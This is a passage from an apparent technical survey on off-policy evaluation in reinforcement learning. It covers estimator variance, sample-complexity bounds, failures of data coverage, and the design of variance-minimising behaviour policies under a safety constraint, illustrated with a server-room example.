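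*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs problems in which the policy collecting the data reacts to a history that the recorded observations don't fully capture. In these problems, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon whichever estimator is used, even if the data cover the states well and the analyst only has to distinguish between two known models.

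### The variance of certainty equivalence

Let $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ and $d_t^b(s,a)$ be the occupancies under the target and behaviour policies at step t, and let $\sigma^2(s,a)$ be the variance of the reward. For large K,

$$\text{MSE} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)^2}{d_t^b(s,a)}\Big[\sigma^2(s,a)+\operatorname{Var}\big(V_{t+1}^\pi(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big)\Big].$$

The data contain about $K d_t^b(s,a)$ visits to a row. Each visit provides one noisy observation of the reward plus the value of the next state. The term in square brackets is the variance of that observation if the reward and the next state are independent given the row. Otherwise, the brackets should contain the variance of the sum. Averaging over the visits divides the variance by $K d_t^b(s,a)$. An error in the row changes the final estimate in proportion to $d_t^\pi(s,a)$, so the row's variance is multiplied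 by $(d_t^\pi(s,a))^2$. Errors in different rows are uncorrelated to a first approximation, so their contributions to the variance add.

If the engineer already knows the transition probabilities, the variance of the next state's value drops out. The earlier server room calculation also treated every reward except the warm state's as known, which leaves a single term in the sum.

Now suppose the engineer knows none of the rewards or transition probabilities. Rewards have variance 1 in the cool state and 16 in the warm state. A cool room at step 2 is worth 2 and a warm one is worth 0, so the value after low fan has variance 1.

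| Step, state and action | Target occupancy | Variance in brackets | Contribution, running the target | Contribution, low fan 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cool, high | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, cool, low | 1/2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2, cool, high | 3/8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 2, cool, low | 3/8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 2, warm, high | 1/4 | 16 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| Total | | | 6.25 | 5.53 |

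The behaviour policy does better because it visits the warm state more often, but worse because it chooses high fan too rarely. The next section covers how to find the policy that minimises the total.

No other estimator can improve on this formula by much in large samples. The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator. Jiang and Li derived it for layered MDPs in which the only reward comes at the end. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) gives the corresponding bound for rewards at every step and proves that a tabular estimator reaches it as K grows. Yin and Wang derived their estimator as importance sampling that uses occupancies instead of whole paths, but the estimator is essentially certainty equivalence. They also note that, in large samples, even a biased estimator can't beat the bound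 throughout a neighbourhood of similar problems.

Plain Monte Carlo does not reach the limit, even with data from the target policy. In the server room its variance is 7.25/K, compared with 6.25/K for certainty equivalence. The difference comes from the target policy's coin tosses. The engineer knows that the coin is fair, but the Monte Carlo average still varies with how many heads come up. The difference would disappear if the target policy never randomised.

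Wang and colleagues simulated a ten-step problem with two states and two actions and ran the target policy for 1,000 episodes. Their 95 per cent intervals were about 0.33 wide with Monte Carlo and 0.25 with certainty equivalence. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so certainty equivalence could match Monte Carlo's interval width with about 44 per cent fewer episodes.

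### From a standard error to a number of episodes

Suppose the engineer wants a standard error of 0.1. The MSE must then be 0.01, so the required number of episodes is the variance per episode divided by 0.01. The target policy has an expected cost of 3 per episode, and the behaviour policy 3.5.

| Policy run | Estimator | Variance per episode | Episodes | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
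| Target | Monte Carlo | 7.25 | 725 | 2,175 |
| Target | Certainty equivalence | 6.25 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Behaviour | Importance sampling | 9.19 | 920 | 3,220 |
| Behaviour | Per-decision importance sampling | 7.97 | 798 | 2,793 |
| Behaviour | Doubly robust, with an exact model | 5.89 | 589 | 2,062 |
| Behaviour | Certainty equivalence | 5.53 | 554 | 1,939 |

An engineer who used importance sampling would conclude that the behaviour policy was worse than running the target policy. With certainty equivalence, the behaviour policy needs 11 per cent fewer episodes than the target, but the expected harm per episode is 17 per cent higher, so it does slightly more harm in total. The same policy reduced total harm when only the warm state's reward was unknown. Whether a policy is good for collecting data therefore depends on the estimator and on what the engineer already knows.

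The engineer has to estimate the variances in this calculation, for example from past data or a short pilot. Without estimates, the engineer can use a worst-case bound. If all rewards lie between −4 and 4, an episode's total lies between −8 and 8 and its variance is at most 64. With that bound, running the target would require 6,400 episodes for the same standard error, about ten times as many as the real variances require.

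The formula is also only an approximation, and the theory gives only a rough guide to how many episodes make it accurate. Yin and Wang's theorem requires K to exceed 16 ln K divided by the smallest occupancy under the behaviour policy. For a test that runs the target in the server room, the smallest occupancy is 1/4, so K must exceed about 380. The planned 625 episodes meet this condition, but at that size the theorem still allows an MSE about 80 per cent above the formula's, plus a remainder. The true excess may be much smaller, and the engineer could check this by simulating the whole test with plausible numbers in the table.

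### Bounds that hold for every problem

Sample-complexity bounds state how many episodes are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For importance sampling, Jiang and Xie give a bound proportional to

$$\frac{C^L\,V_{\max}^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where C is the largest ratio π/b for any action and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The exponential dependence on L is the same problem as before.

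Yin and Wang's bound for certainty equivalence has no such term. Take S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose the data visit every row about equally often. To evaluate one policy, a version of their estimator that splits the data into batches needs roughly

$$K \approx \frac{L^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε quadruples the number of episodes, and so does doubling the horizon. Earlier analyses of the same kind of estimator gave $L^4S^3A/\varepsilon^2$, which is 10,000 times larger for ten steps and ten states. The estimator hardly changed, but the proofs improved.

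When the target policy collects its own data, the sum in the variance formula cannot exceed the variance of an episode's total reward, which is at most $L^2/4$. The sum therefore grows no faster than $L^2$, rather than $L^3$, even though it covers $L$ steps and the value of the next state can have a variance of order $L^2$ at any one step.

Finding a good policy takes more data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an $L^3$ dependence as unavoidable for tabular learning, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the same dependence for learning from a fixed dataset with good coverage. Yin and Wang's guarantee holds for all deterministic policies at once, so the engineer could choose among them, and it needs about $L^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

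The bound containing $SA$ applies to data spread evenly over the table. Instance-dependent bounds use the occupancies of the particular problem, and the variance formula above is the most precise of these for large $K$. A common simplification measures coverage by the largest value of $d^\pi/d^b$, so one undersampled row can determine the bound even if it contributes little to the error. Jiang and Xie's review describes an alternative that is never larger, the average of $(d^\pi/d^b)^2$ over the data. For the server room's behaviour policy, the largest ratio is 2.4, for high fan at step 2, while the average square is about 1.35.

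*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) refines such bounds for values that are linear in a set of features. A table is the case with one feature per row. The paper's bound has a single coverage measure, calculated from the data, and no lower-order terms. Earlier results also depended on a quantity that, in a table, gets worse if any row has few visits, even a row that hardly affects the target policy's value. Wang and colleagues (2026) approximate the full distribution of the error by simulating new datasets from the estimated model, which matters for the confidence bounds used in deployment decisions.

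### When the data never contain what the target does

All these results assume coverage, meaning that the behaviour policy has a positive probability of visiting every state–action pair that the target uses. If it doesn't, the variance formula divides by zero. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that, without coverage, collecting more episodes from the same behaviour policy does not guarantee that the estimate converges to the target's value.

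The software will usually produce a number anyway. Yin and Wang set the rewards and transition probabilities of unseen pairs to zero, which causes no lasting error under their assumptions because such gaps disappear as the data grow. But if the engineer applies this rule to logs from the server room's baseline, which always runs the fan high, the estimated value of a cool room at step 2 is ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5. At step 1, high fan gives 1 + 0.5 and low fan counts as zero, so the estimate converges on 0.75, while the true value is 3.5. Ordinary importance sampling converges on 0.5. Both estimates become more stable as the logs get longer, so a small standard error does not rule out this mistake.

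The same rule is worse for costs. It gives the target an expected cost of 0.75, below the baseline's 2, when the true figure is 3, so a policy can look safe because the harm it does is missing from the data.

Jiang and Li used a more cautious rule in their mountain-car experiment. They gave each unseen pair the worst possible reward and assumed that the state would not change. With a worst reward of −4, this rule gives a value of −3 in the server room. The true value could be lower, since low fan might also lead to a warm room with an average reward of −4. If average rewards can be anywhere between −4 and 4, even unlimited baseline data are consistent with any value for the target from −4.25 to 5.75, and only data on the unseen pairs or outside knowledge can narrow that range.

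Outside knowledge sometimes removes the need for data. Chen and colleagues show that in one-step problems, importance sampling remains unbiased if the behaviour policy skips an action whose reward is zero, because the missing observations would have added nothing to the sum. But the engineer has to know in advance that the reward is zero, and in a longer problem would also have to consider the rewards that follow the action.

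Coverage can also fail by chance. If a behaviour policy visits a state-action pair in 1 per cent of episodes, it has a 37 per cent chance of missing that pair in 100 episodes, and it needs 299 episodes to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. Estimates can be very unreliable in this range, as Wang and colleagues' simulations show. They used a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each move and −50 for a fall, and collected data with a slightly randomised policy instead of the target policy. They resampled whole episodes to calculate 95 per cent intervals, whose average width was 944 with 50 episodes, 67 with 100 and 5.6 with 200. From 200 to 1,000 episodes the width fell by a factor of about 2.25, close to the √5 that the variance formula predicts. From 50 to 200 episodes it fell by a factor of about 170, when the formula would have predicted 2. The engineer should therefore count the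 expected visits to each pair the target policy uses before relying on a calculated sample size, and plan a longer test if any count is close to zero.

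## Allocating samples when every action is safe

The variance of the certainty-equivalence estimate depends on how often the behaviour policy visits each row of the table. If every action is safe, the engineer can choose the behaviour policy for accuracy alone. With one state, the best policy has a simple formula, which extends to tree MDPs but not to problems where paths share states.

### One state

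Suppose there is one state, and the engineer divides n samples among the actions. If action a gets T(a) of them, its share is b(a) = T(a)/n, and the earlier variance formula reduces to

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{b(a)}.$$

One more sample of action a reduces the MSE by about π(a)²σ²(a)/T(a)². At the best split this reduction is the same for every action, because otherwise the engineer could gain by moving a sample from one action to another. T(a) must therefore be proportional to π(a)σ(a):

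$$b^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\sigma(a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\sigma(a')}, \qquad \text{minimum MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\sigma(a)\Big)^2.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, and use it to design surveys. *Finite Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* (Carpentier and Munos, 2011) treats the groups in such a survey as the arms of a bandit, where the size of each group corresponds to π(a).

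Suppose the target policy takes one action 95 per cent of the time, with a reward variance of 0.01, and another 5 per cent of the time, with a reward variance of 20. Samples should be allocated in proportion to π(a)σ(a), which is 0.095 for the first action and 0.224 for the second, so the second should get about 70 per cent of them.

| Split | Share of noisy action | Variance per sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.01 | Uses of noisy action |
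|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own | 5% | 1.01 | 10,095 | 505 |
| Even | 50% | 0.118 | 1,181 | 590 |
| Optimal | 70% | 0.102 | 1,016 | 713 |

The most informative action here is the noisy one, which the target policy seldom takes. A sensible target policy may avoid an action because it is dangerous, so a safety constraint will matter most in cases like this. The optimal split needs a tenth as many samples as running the target policy, but it takes the noisy action 14 times as often per sample and about 40 per cent more often in total. If that action is the only harmful one, the optimal split does more harm than running the target policy to the same accuracy.

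The even split does almost as well as the optimal one. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\frac{\text{MSE}(b)}{\text{MSE}(b^*)} = 1 + \sum_a \frac{(b(a)-b^*(a))^2}{b(a)}.$$

A small error in the split raises the MSE only in proportion to the error's square, so an engineer with rough guesses of the variances can get most of the benefit. However, because b(a) is in the denominator, the MSE becomes large when an important action gets far too few samples. The target policy's own split undersamples such an action, and its MSE is ten times the minimum.

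### Looking ahead in a tree

With several states, an action affects both which reward is observed and which state comes next. Mukherjee and colleagues solve the sample allocation problem for tree MDPs in *ReVar*. They start with an oracle that is given the transition probabilities and reward variances, and work backwards from the last level of the tree.

Suppose the data visit a last-level state s a total of N times. Nothing follows that state, so the one-state rule applies and the best estimate of its value has variance B(s)²/N, where B(s) = Σ π(a|s)σ(s,a). Now move up a level and let N be the number of visits to a state there. Action a gets Nb(a|s) samples, and each next state s′ gets about Nb(a|s)P(s′|s,a) visits. The estimate for s′ has variance B(s′)² divided by those visits, and affects the estimate for s with weight π(a|s)P(s′|s,a). Adding up the contributions gives

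$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{b(a|s)}\Big[\sigma^2(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)B(s')^2\Big].$$

This has the same form as the one-state problem, with the square brackets in place of σ²(a). The solution is therefore

$$b^*(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)B(s')^2},$$

and B(s) is the sum of the right-hand side over all actions. It normalises the probabilities at s, and it also measures how much uncertainty remains from s onwards, which is what the level above needs. Repeating the calculation up to the starting state gives the whole policy, and the MSE after K episodes is about B(s₁)²/K.

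Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the recursion with a two-level tree in which the target policy chooses each of two actions with probability ½. At the root, the rewards of actions 1 and 2 have variances of 400 and 600. Action 1 leads to a state where both rewards have variance 400, so B = 20. Action 2 leads to a state where both rewards have variance 4, so B = 2. The root weights are therefore ½√(400 + 400) = 14.1 for action 1 and ½√(600 + 4) = 12.3 for action 2. The best split gives 0.535 of the samples to action 1 and 0.465 to action 2, although action 2's immediate reward has the higher variance.

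The example shows the right direction, but the gain is small. The optimal split gives a variance per episode of 698.6, about 0.5 per cent below the 702 from an even split. Considering only immediate variances would give a split of 0.45 to 0.55 and a variance of about 719, which is worse than running the target policy.

The differences are larger in the tree that Mukherjee and colleagues use for their first experiment. It has four levels and 15 states, and every state offers the quiet and noisy actions from the one-state example, with the same target probabilities. Without discounting, the recursion gives the noisy action a share of 24 per cent at the root, 30 and 41 per cent at the next two levels, and 70 per cent at the last. The share is lower early in the episode because the noisy action leads to a branch that the target enters only 5 per cent of the time, so the rest of the episode provides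 little information about the target's value. The recursion achieves a variance of 0.89 per episode, compared with 4.04 for running the target. Applying the one-state rule, with a share of 70 per cent at all four levels, gives 4.17.

### When paths share states

The recursion relies on each state having a single parent. In a layered MDP, episodes can reach a state from different earlier states and actions, so the value of sending an episode there depends on how many others arrive by other routes. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the formulas for the best proportions then contain the proportions themselves, even with only three levels. They approximate the best proportions by running the same backward recursion as if each state had its own separate branch.

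An exact solution is still possible if the engineer chooses occupancies instead of action probabilities. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the behaviour policy's occupancy at step t. With known transition probabilities, the problem is

$$\min_x \sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)^2\,\sigma^2(s,a)}{x_t(s,a)}$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_1(s_1,a)=1, \qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,x_t(s,a), \qquad x_t(s,a)\ge 0.$$

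The linear constraints require that every episode begin in the starting state and that visits to a state equal arrivals there. Each term of the objective, a constant divided by $x_t(s,a)$, is convex, so their sum is convex. Standard software can therefore find the global minimum. Dividing $x_t(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of state s then gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

This program is derived by combining the variance formula with a technique from active exploration, the study of how to move through an environment to measure it well. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech and Lazaric, 2019) considers a single measuring station that must travel between sites to estimate the pollution at each one. The objective is the average of σ²(s)/η(s), where η(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s. The problem is not convex when the policy and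 η are separate unknowns, because the constraint multiplies them, but it becomes convex in the joint distribution of states and actions. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the same change of variables to learn transition probabilities, and *κ-Explorer* (2026) optimises over occupancies to limit the worst error in any row of the transition table. None of these objectives includes a target policy, whereas in evaluation the weights $d_t^\pi(s,a)^2$ determine how much each error matters.

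In the server room, the cool state at step 2 has two parents because the room can be cool after either fan speed. The following results assume known transition probabilities.

| Behaviour policy | Probability of low fan at step 1 | Variance per episode | Expected cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 5.75 | 3.00 |
| Low fan three times in four at both steps | 0.75 | 5.20 | 3.50 |
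| Tree recursion | 0.69 | 4.93 | 3.37 |
| Convex program | 0.73 | 4.89 | 3.46 |

The last two policies choose evenly between the fan speeds in a cool room at step 2. The tree recursion starts with low fan slightly too rarely because it treats a cool room after high fan and a cool room after low fan as different states, each requiring its own data. Since the two share data, the collector can send more episodes towards the warm state. The error raises the variance by less than 1 per cent here, but the loss could be larger in other problems.

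If the engineer must also estimate the transition probabilities from the data, the full bracketed variance from the earlier formula replaces σ² in the objective. That variance doesn't depend on the behaviour policy, so the program remains convex. The minimum in the server room is 5.23, at a probability of 0.74, compared with 6.25 for the target policy. With the best behaviour policy, a standard error of 0.1 takes 524 episodes instead of 625. The expected cost per episode is 16 per cent higher than under the target policy, but the total over the whole test is slightly lower, at about 1,830 instead of 1,875.

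The program minimises a large-sample variance, which can be inaccurate for a short test. Tarbouriech and Lazaric give an example with three states in a row, where the two end states are noisy and the middle one is nearly noiseless. The best long-run policy divides its time between the ends and rarely crosses the middle, so a short run can stay at one end and never measure the other. Restarting each episode from a fixed state reduces this problem, because the expected number of visits in K episodes is then exactly K times the occupancy. A state-action pair with a small occupancy may still get no visits.

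### Learning the variances during the test

Engineers rarely know the reward variances in advance. In *ReVar*, Mukherjee and colleagues propose an algorithm of the same name, short for reduced variance sampling, that estimates the variances as it collects data and uses those estimates in place of the true values in the tree recursion.

For each state–action pair with T samples so far, it computes an upper confidence bound on the standard deviation:

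$$\hat\sigma^{u}(s,a) = \hat\sigma(s,a) + 2c\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(SAn(n+1)/\delta\big)}{T(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and c sets how cautious the bound is. It estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies. After each episode it runs the recursion from the last level to the first, which gives a desired share $\hat b(a|s)$ for every action. During the next episode it takes, in each state, the action with the largest ratio $\hat b(a|s)/T(s,a)$, the one furthest behind its desired share.

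The added term keeps the upper bound high until there are enough samples to justify a low estimate. Without it, if the first two rewards from a noisy action happened to be equal, the sample standard deviation would be zero and the collector would never try the action again.

Choosing the action deterministically also reduces variance, because drawing actions at random from $\hat b$ would make the actual counts vary around the desired ones. However, importance sampling can't use the resulting data. In any given situation the behaviour policy takes one action with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, so the ratios are undefined for the actions it skipped.

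**What the regret bound means.** Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret, its MSE minus the oracle's, is of order $n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithms. The proof assumes bounded rewards and known transition probabilities. The exponent may look like a faster rate of convergence than 1/n, but it applies only to the excess over the oracle. If the oracle's MSE is v/n, the bound has the form

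$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{C}{n^{3/2}} = \frac{v}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{C/v}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

The MSE still falls as 1/n, and its relative excess over the oracle's falls as 1/√n. For example, if C/v is 5, the MSE is at most 50 per cent above the oracle's after 100 samples and at most 5 per cent above it after 10,000. Learning the variances is thus equivalent to needing roughly 50 extra samples in the first case and 500 in the second. With a fixed suboptimal policy, the relative excess does not fall to zero. In the one-state example, running the target policy gives ten times the oracle's MSE however long the test lasts.

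The constant C can be very large. It is proportional to the smallest ideal share of any action raised to the power −3/2, so a smallest share of 1 per cent multiplies the relevant term by 1,000. For the one-state problem, Carpentier and Munos prove a bound of order $n^{-3/2}$ that depends on the arms in a similar way, and another of order $n^{-4/3}$ that holds for any distributions. *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (2013) describes the second as minimax optimal, which means that no method can achieve a better rate on the hardest problems. Under the second bound, the relative excess falls only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many samples, compared with four times under the first. Both are upper bounds, and the actual excess on an easy problem may be much smaller because small errors in the split add to it only in proportion to their square.

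On the four-level tree, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the algorithm with the oracle, with running the target policy, and with a bandit method that considers only the current state. The algorithm's MSE eventually matched the oracle's, while the other two methods' MSEs remained well above it. The calculation above suggests that the bandit method did badly because it ignores later states, which can cancel the whole benefit of sampling noisy actions.

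The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with random movement. The target policy moves right or down with probability 0.45 each, and left or up with probability 0.05 each. Different paths can pass through the same state, so the tree formula is only an approximation. The algorithm still had a lower MSE than running the target policy, and eventually a lower one than the oracle. It could beat the oracle because the oracle used the true variances in a formula that is not optimal on a grid. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret, because the paper describes left and up as the noisy actions but lists a variance of 0.01 for all four.

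The algorithm worked best with c = 1. With c at 0 or 0.1, it explored too little and relied on poor variance estimates, and with c at 10 it explored too much. The theory requires c = 2η + 4η² when rewards lie between −η and η, which is 6 even for η = 1, because the proof has to cover many unlikely events at once. An engineer would probably want to choose c by simulation before the test.

The algorithm also does not try to visit rows whose transitions are uncertain; it estimates transition probabilities from whatever data it has. Mukherjee and colleagues leave exploring those rows to future work.

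Tarbouriech and Lazaric's algorithm learns variances in a problem with shared states, although it too needs known transitions. At the start of each round, it gives every state an artificial reward equal to an optimistic variance estimate divided by the square of the share of time spent there so far. It then solves an ordinary MDP to find the policy that maximises this reward, and runs that policy for the rest of the round. Noisy or rarely visited states have higher rewards, so the policy tends to visit them more, and their rewards fall as data arrive. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, which solves a convex problem through a series of linear ones. It could be adapted to policy evaluation by using $d_t^\pi(s,a)^2\sigma^2(s,a)/x_t(s,a)^2$ as the reward, though the known guarantees cover only the original objective.

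On 100 random five-state problems, their algorithm's error was 31 per cent above the best asymptotic value after 500 steps and 10 per cent above it after 1,000. Choosing actions uniformly at random gave errors 218 and 104 per cent above that value. Their bound on the relative excess falls as $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ of the one-state problem, because each policy has to run for some time before its visits settle into the intended proportions. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this slower rate.

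### Designing data for importance sampling

All the allocations so far assume that the engineer will analyse the data with certainty equivalence. Other work chooses the behaviour policy for importance sampling, for which the best choice can be very different.

*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that if transitions and rewards are deterministic and every total reward is positive, some behaviour policy gives a perfect estimate from a single episode. This policy produces each episode with its probability under the target policy, multiplied by the episode's total reward and divided by the target's value. Suppose the target chooses evenly between actions with rewards of 1 and 3, so its value is 2. A behaviour policy that chooses them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 gives weights of 2 and 2/3, so the weighted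 reward is 2 in either case. Finding this policy requires knowing the rewards, and an engineer who knew them could calculate the target's value without collecting data.

In a one-state problem with noisy rewards, the best policy for importance sampling chooses actions in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)^2+\sigma^2(a)},$$

where μ(a) is the average reward. Large rewards therefore attract samples even if they have no noise. Take the quiet and noisy actions from before and suppose both have an average reward of 10. Importance sampling's best policy then chooses the noisy action only 5.5 per cent of the time, and its variance is 0.97 per sample. Certainty equivalence still gives it 70 per cent and has a variance of 0.10. If both averages were zero, the two rules would agree. The doubly robust estimator removes most of this dependence on the averages, and with an exact model its best policy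 in a one-state problem is again proportional to π(a)σ(a).

Hanna and colleagues use gradient descent to search for a good behaviour policy. Their algorithm starts with the target policy, runs a batch of episodes, and makes the actions in each episode more likely in proportion to the square of that episode's weighted total reward. Episodes with large rewards become more common, which lowers their weights, until the two effects balance. Every episode gives an unbiased estimate whichever policy produced it, so the final estimate can use all the data from the search.

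One experiment used a four-by-four grid and two target policies from different stages of training. After 1,000 iterations of the search for a behaviour policy, 100 further episodes from the learned policy gave an MSE 85 per cent lower than 100 on-policy episodes for the half-trained target, and 31 per cent lower for the fully trained one. These figures exclude the data used in the search. During the search, the improvement was significant for both targets but small for the fully trained one, whose total rewards varied much less to begin with. In a larger grid with random movement, a doubly robust version had an MSE 57 per cent lower than an on-policy estimator that used the same model.

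The method helps most when the target rarely takes an action with a very large reward. It can't help when the variance comes from the environment, such as from a random event that multiplies rewards by 1,000 regardless of the policy. It also needs a suitable step size. Chen and colleagues note that the step sizes Hanna and colleagues report differ by a factor of up to 100,000 between environments, and that tuning them uses up online data. They add that gradient descent can converge to a poor local solution.

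Robust on-policy sampling, from Zhong and colleagues (2022), has the more modest aim of bringing the proportions of actions in the data closer to those the target policy would produce on average. It does this by shifting the behaviour policy towards actions that are under-represented in the data so far. Like certainty equivalence, this removes the error caused by randomness in the target's choice of actions. Because it keeps to the target's proportions, however, it does not send extra samples to noisy actions. According to Chen and colleagues, it requires past data to consist of complete episodes from known policies similar to the target.

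Liu and Zhang (2024) derive a formula for the behaviour policy b that minimises the variance of per-decision importance sampling, and learn that policy from past data before the test begins. The formula can be derived by working backwards from the end of an episode. Let M(s,a) be the expected square of the sum of the immediate reward and the weighted rewards that follow it. The variance from state s onwards is smallest when b(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s)√M(s,a). Unlike the tree recursion, this formula works when paths share states, because importance sampling treats each episode separately and the best choice in a state doesn't depend on how other episodes arrived there.

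For the server room, this calculation gives low fan a probability of 0.61 at step 1 and 0.69 in a cool room at step 2. The variance per episode is 5.86, compared with 7.25 for Monte Carlo. Analysing the same data with certainty equivalence would reduce the variance to 5.70, and designing the data collection for certainty equivalence would reduce it to 5.23. The convex program is therefore usually the better choice when the table is small and the state description is trustworthy. The importance-sampling designs make more sense when the table is too big to fill or the Markov assumption is in doubt.

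| Method | What it minimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *ReVar* | Variance of certainty equivalence in a tree | Online episodes |
| Convex program | Variance of certainty equivalence with shared states | Transition probabilities and reward variances |
| Behaviour policy search | Variance of importance sampling | Complete online episodes and a tuned step size |
| Robust on-policy sampling | Gap between the data and the target's proportions | The target's action probabilities and, for past data, those of the policies that produced them |
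| Liu and Zhang's design | Variance of per-decision importance sampling | Past data from a system that has not changed |

More recent work relaxes some of these requirements. Chen and colleagues (2026) choose a behaviour policy for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. They also describe work by Russo and Pacchiano (2025) on adaptive exploration for evaluating several target policies at once. The convex program also extends to several targets. The variance of each target's estimate is convex in the same occupancies, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the engineer can minimise the largest variance.

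## Adding the safety constraint when costs and variances are known

The convex program for allocating samples chooses occupancies, and a policy's safety value is a weighted sum of those same occupancies. If $\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ is the average safety value of a state-action pair and $x_t(s,a)$ is the behaviour policy's occupancy at step t, then

$$V_{\text{safe}}^{b} = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a).$$

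An engineer who knows these averages can therefore add the cumulative floor to the program as one more linear inequality:

$$\min_x \sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)^2\,\sigma^2(s,a)}{x_t(s,a)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0},$$

together with the earlier constraints that make x a valid set of occupancies. The program is still convex. A fixed ceiling on expected cost has the same form, and a ban simply sets the forbidden occupancies to zero.

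When the costs are known, a plan gains nothing by building up a surplus with safe policies and using it to offset risky ones, even though the floor applies to a running total. Mukherjee and colleagues restate that the average of several valid sets of occupancies is also valid, and that every valid set comes from some policy. Suppose a plan uses a different policy in every episode and meets the floor at the end. A single policy with the plan's average occupancies makes the same expected number of visits to every pair, so it has the same large-sample variance. Its safety value is the plan's average, which is at least $(1-\alpha)V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}$, so it meets the floor in every episode. The engineer can therefore solve the program once and run the resulting policy throughout.

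### Alternating with the baseline

A simpler plan needs only the safety values of two policies. The collector runs a behaviour policy b in $K_b$ of the K episodes and the baseline in the rest. The floor then requires

$$(K-K_b)\,V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0} + K_b\,V_{\text{safe}}^{b} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,K\,V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0},$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{K_b}{K} \ \le\ \frac{\alpha\,V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}}{V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}-V_{\text{safe}}^{b}}$$

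whenever b is less safe than the baseline. If the right side is 1 or more, b meets the floor by itself and the collector doesn't need the baseline. Otherwise enough baseline episodes have to come first.

In the server room, with known transition probabilities, the best unconstrained policy starts with low fan 73 per cent of the time and has an expected cost of about 3.46. On the earlier scale, where the baseline's safety value is 10, this policy's is about 8.54. The table compares the constrained program with alternating between this policy and the baseline.

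| Tolerance α | Permitted average cost | Low fan at step 1, best safe policy | Variance per episode, best safe policy | Variance per episode, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 9.98 | 10.82 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 5.75 | 5.91 |
| 0.15 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 4.89 | 4.89 |

At α = 0.15 the constraint has no effect. At α = 0.1 the best safe policy is the target policy. Alternating is only slightly worse in this example, by 3 per cent at α = 0.1 and 8 per cent at α = 0.05. It is worse because the baseline always picks high fan, so alternating collects too little data about low fan when the room is cool at step 2. Both plans visit the warm state equally often, because no policy in the server room is safer than the baseline and so none offsets the risk of those visits better.

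### When some action is safer than the baseline

Alternating can do much worse when such a lower-cost way exists. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an impossibility result using a one-state, three-action problem that also shows this effect. The baseline always takes action 0, and the target policy chooses each action with probability 1/3.

| Action | Average safety value | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
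| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Nearly all the uncertainty about the target's value comes from action 2, which is also the only unsafe action. Action 1 has a safety value of 0.6, and with α = 0.1 the floor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The next table gives four ways to divide n samples. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report these figures, which follow from the variance formula for certainty equivalence. The last column is the total safety value lost, relative to running the baseline, by the time the standard error reaches 0.01.

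| Plan | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Average safety value | MSE × n | Safety value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.888 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 155 |
| Best safe split | 0.038 | 0.719 | 0.244 | 0.45 | 0.117 | 59 |
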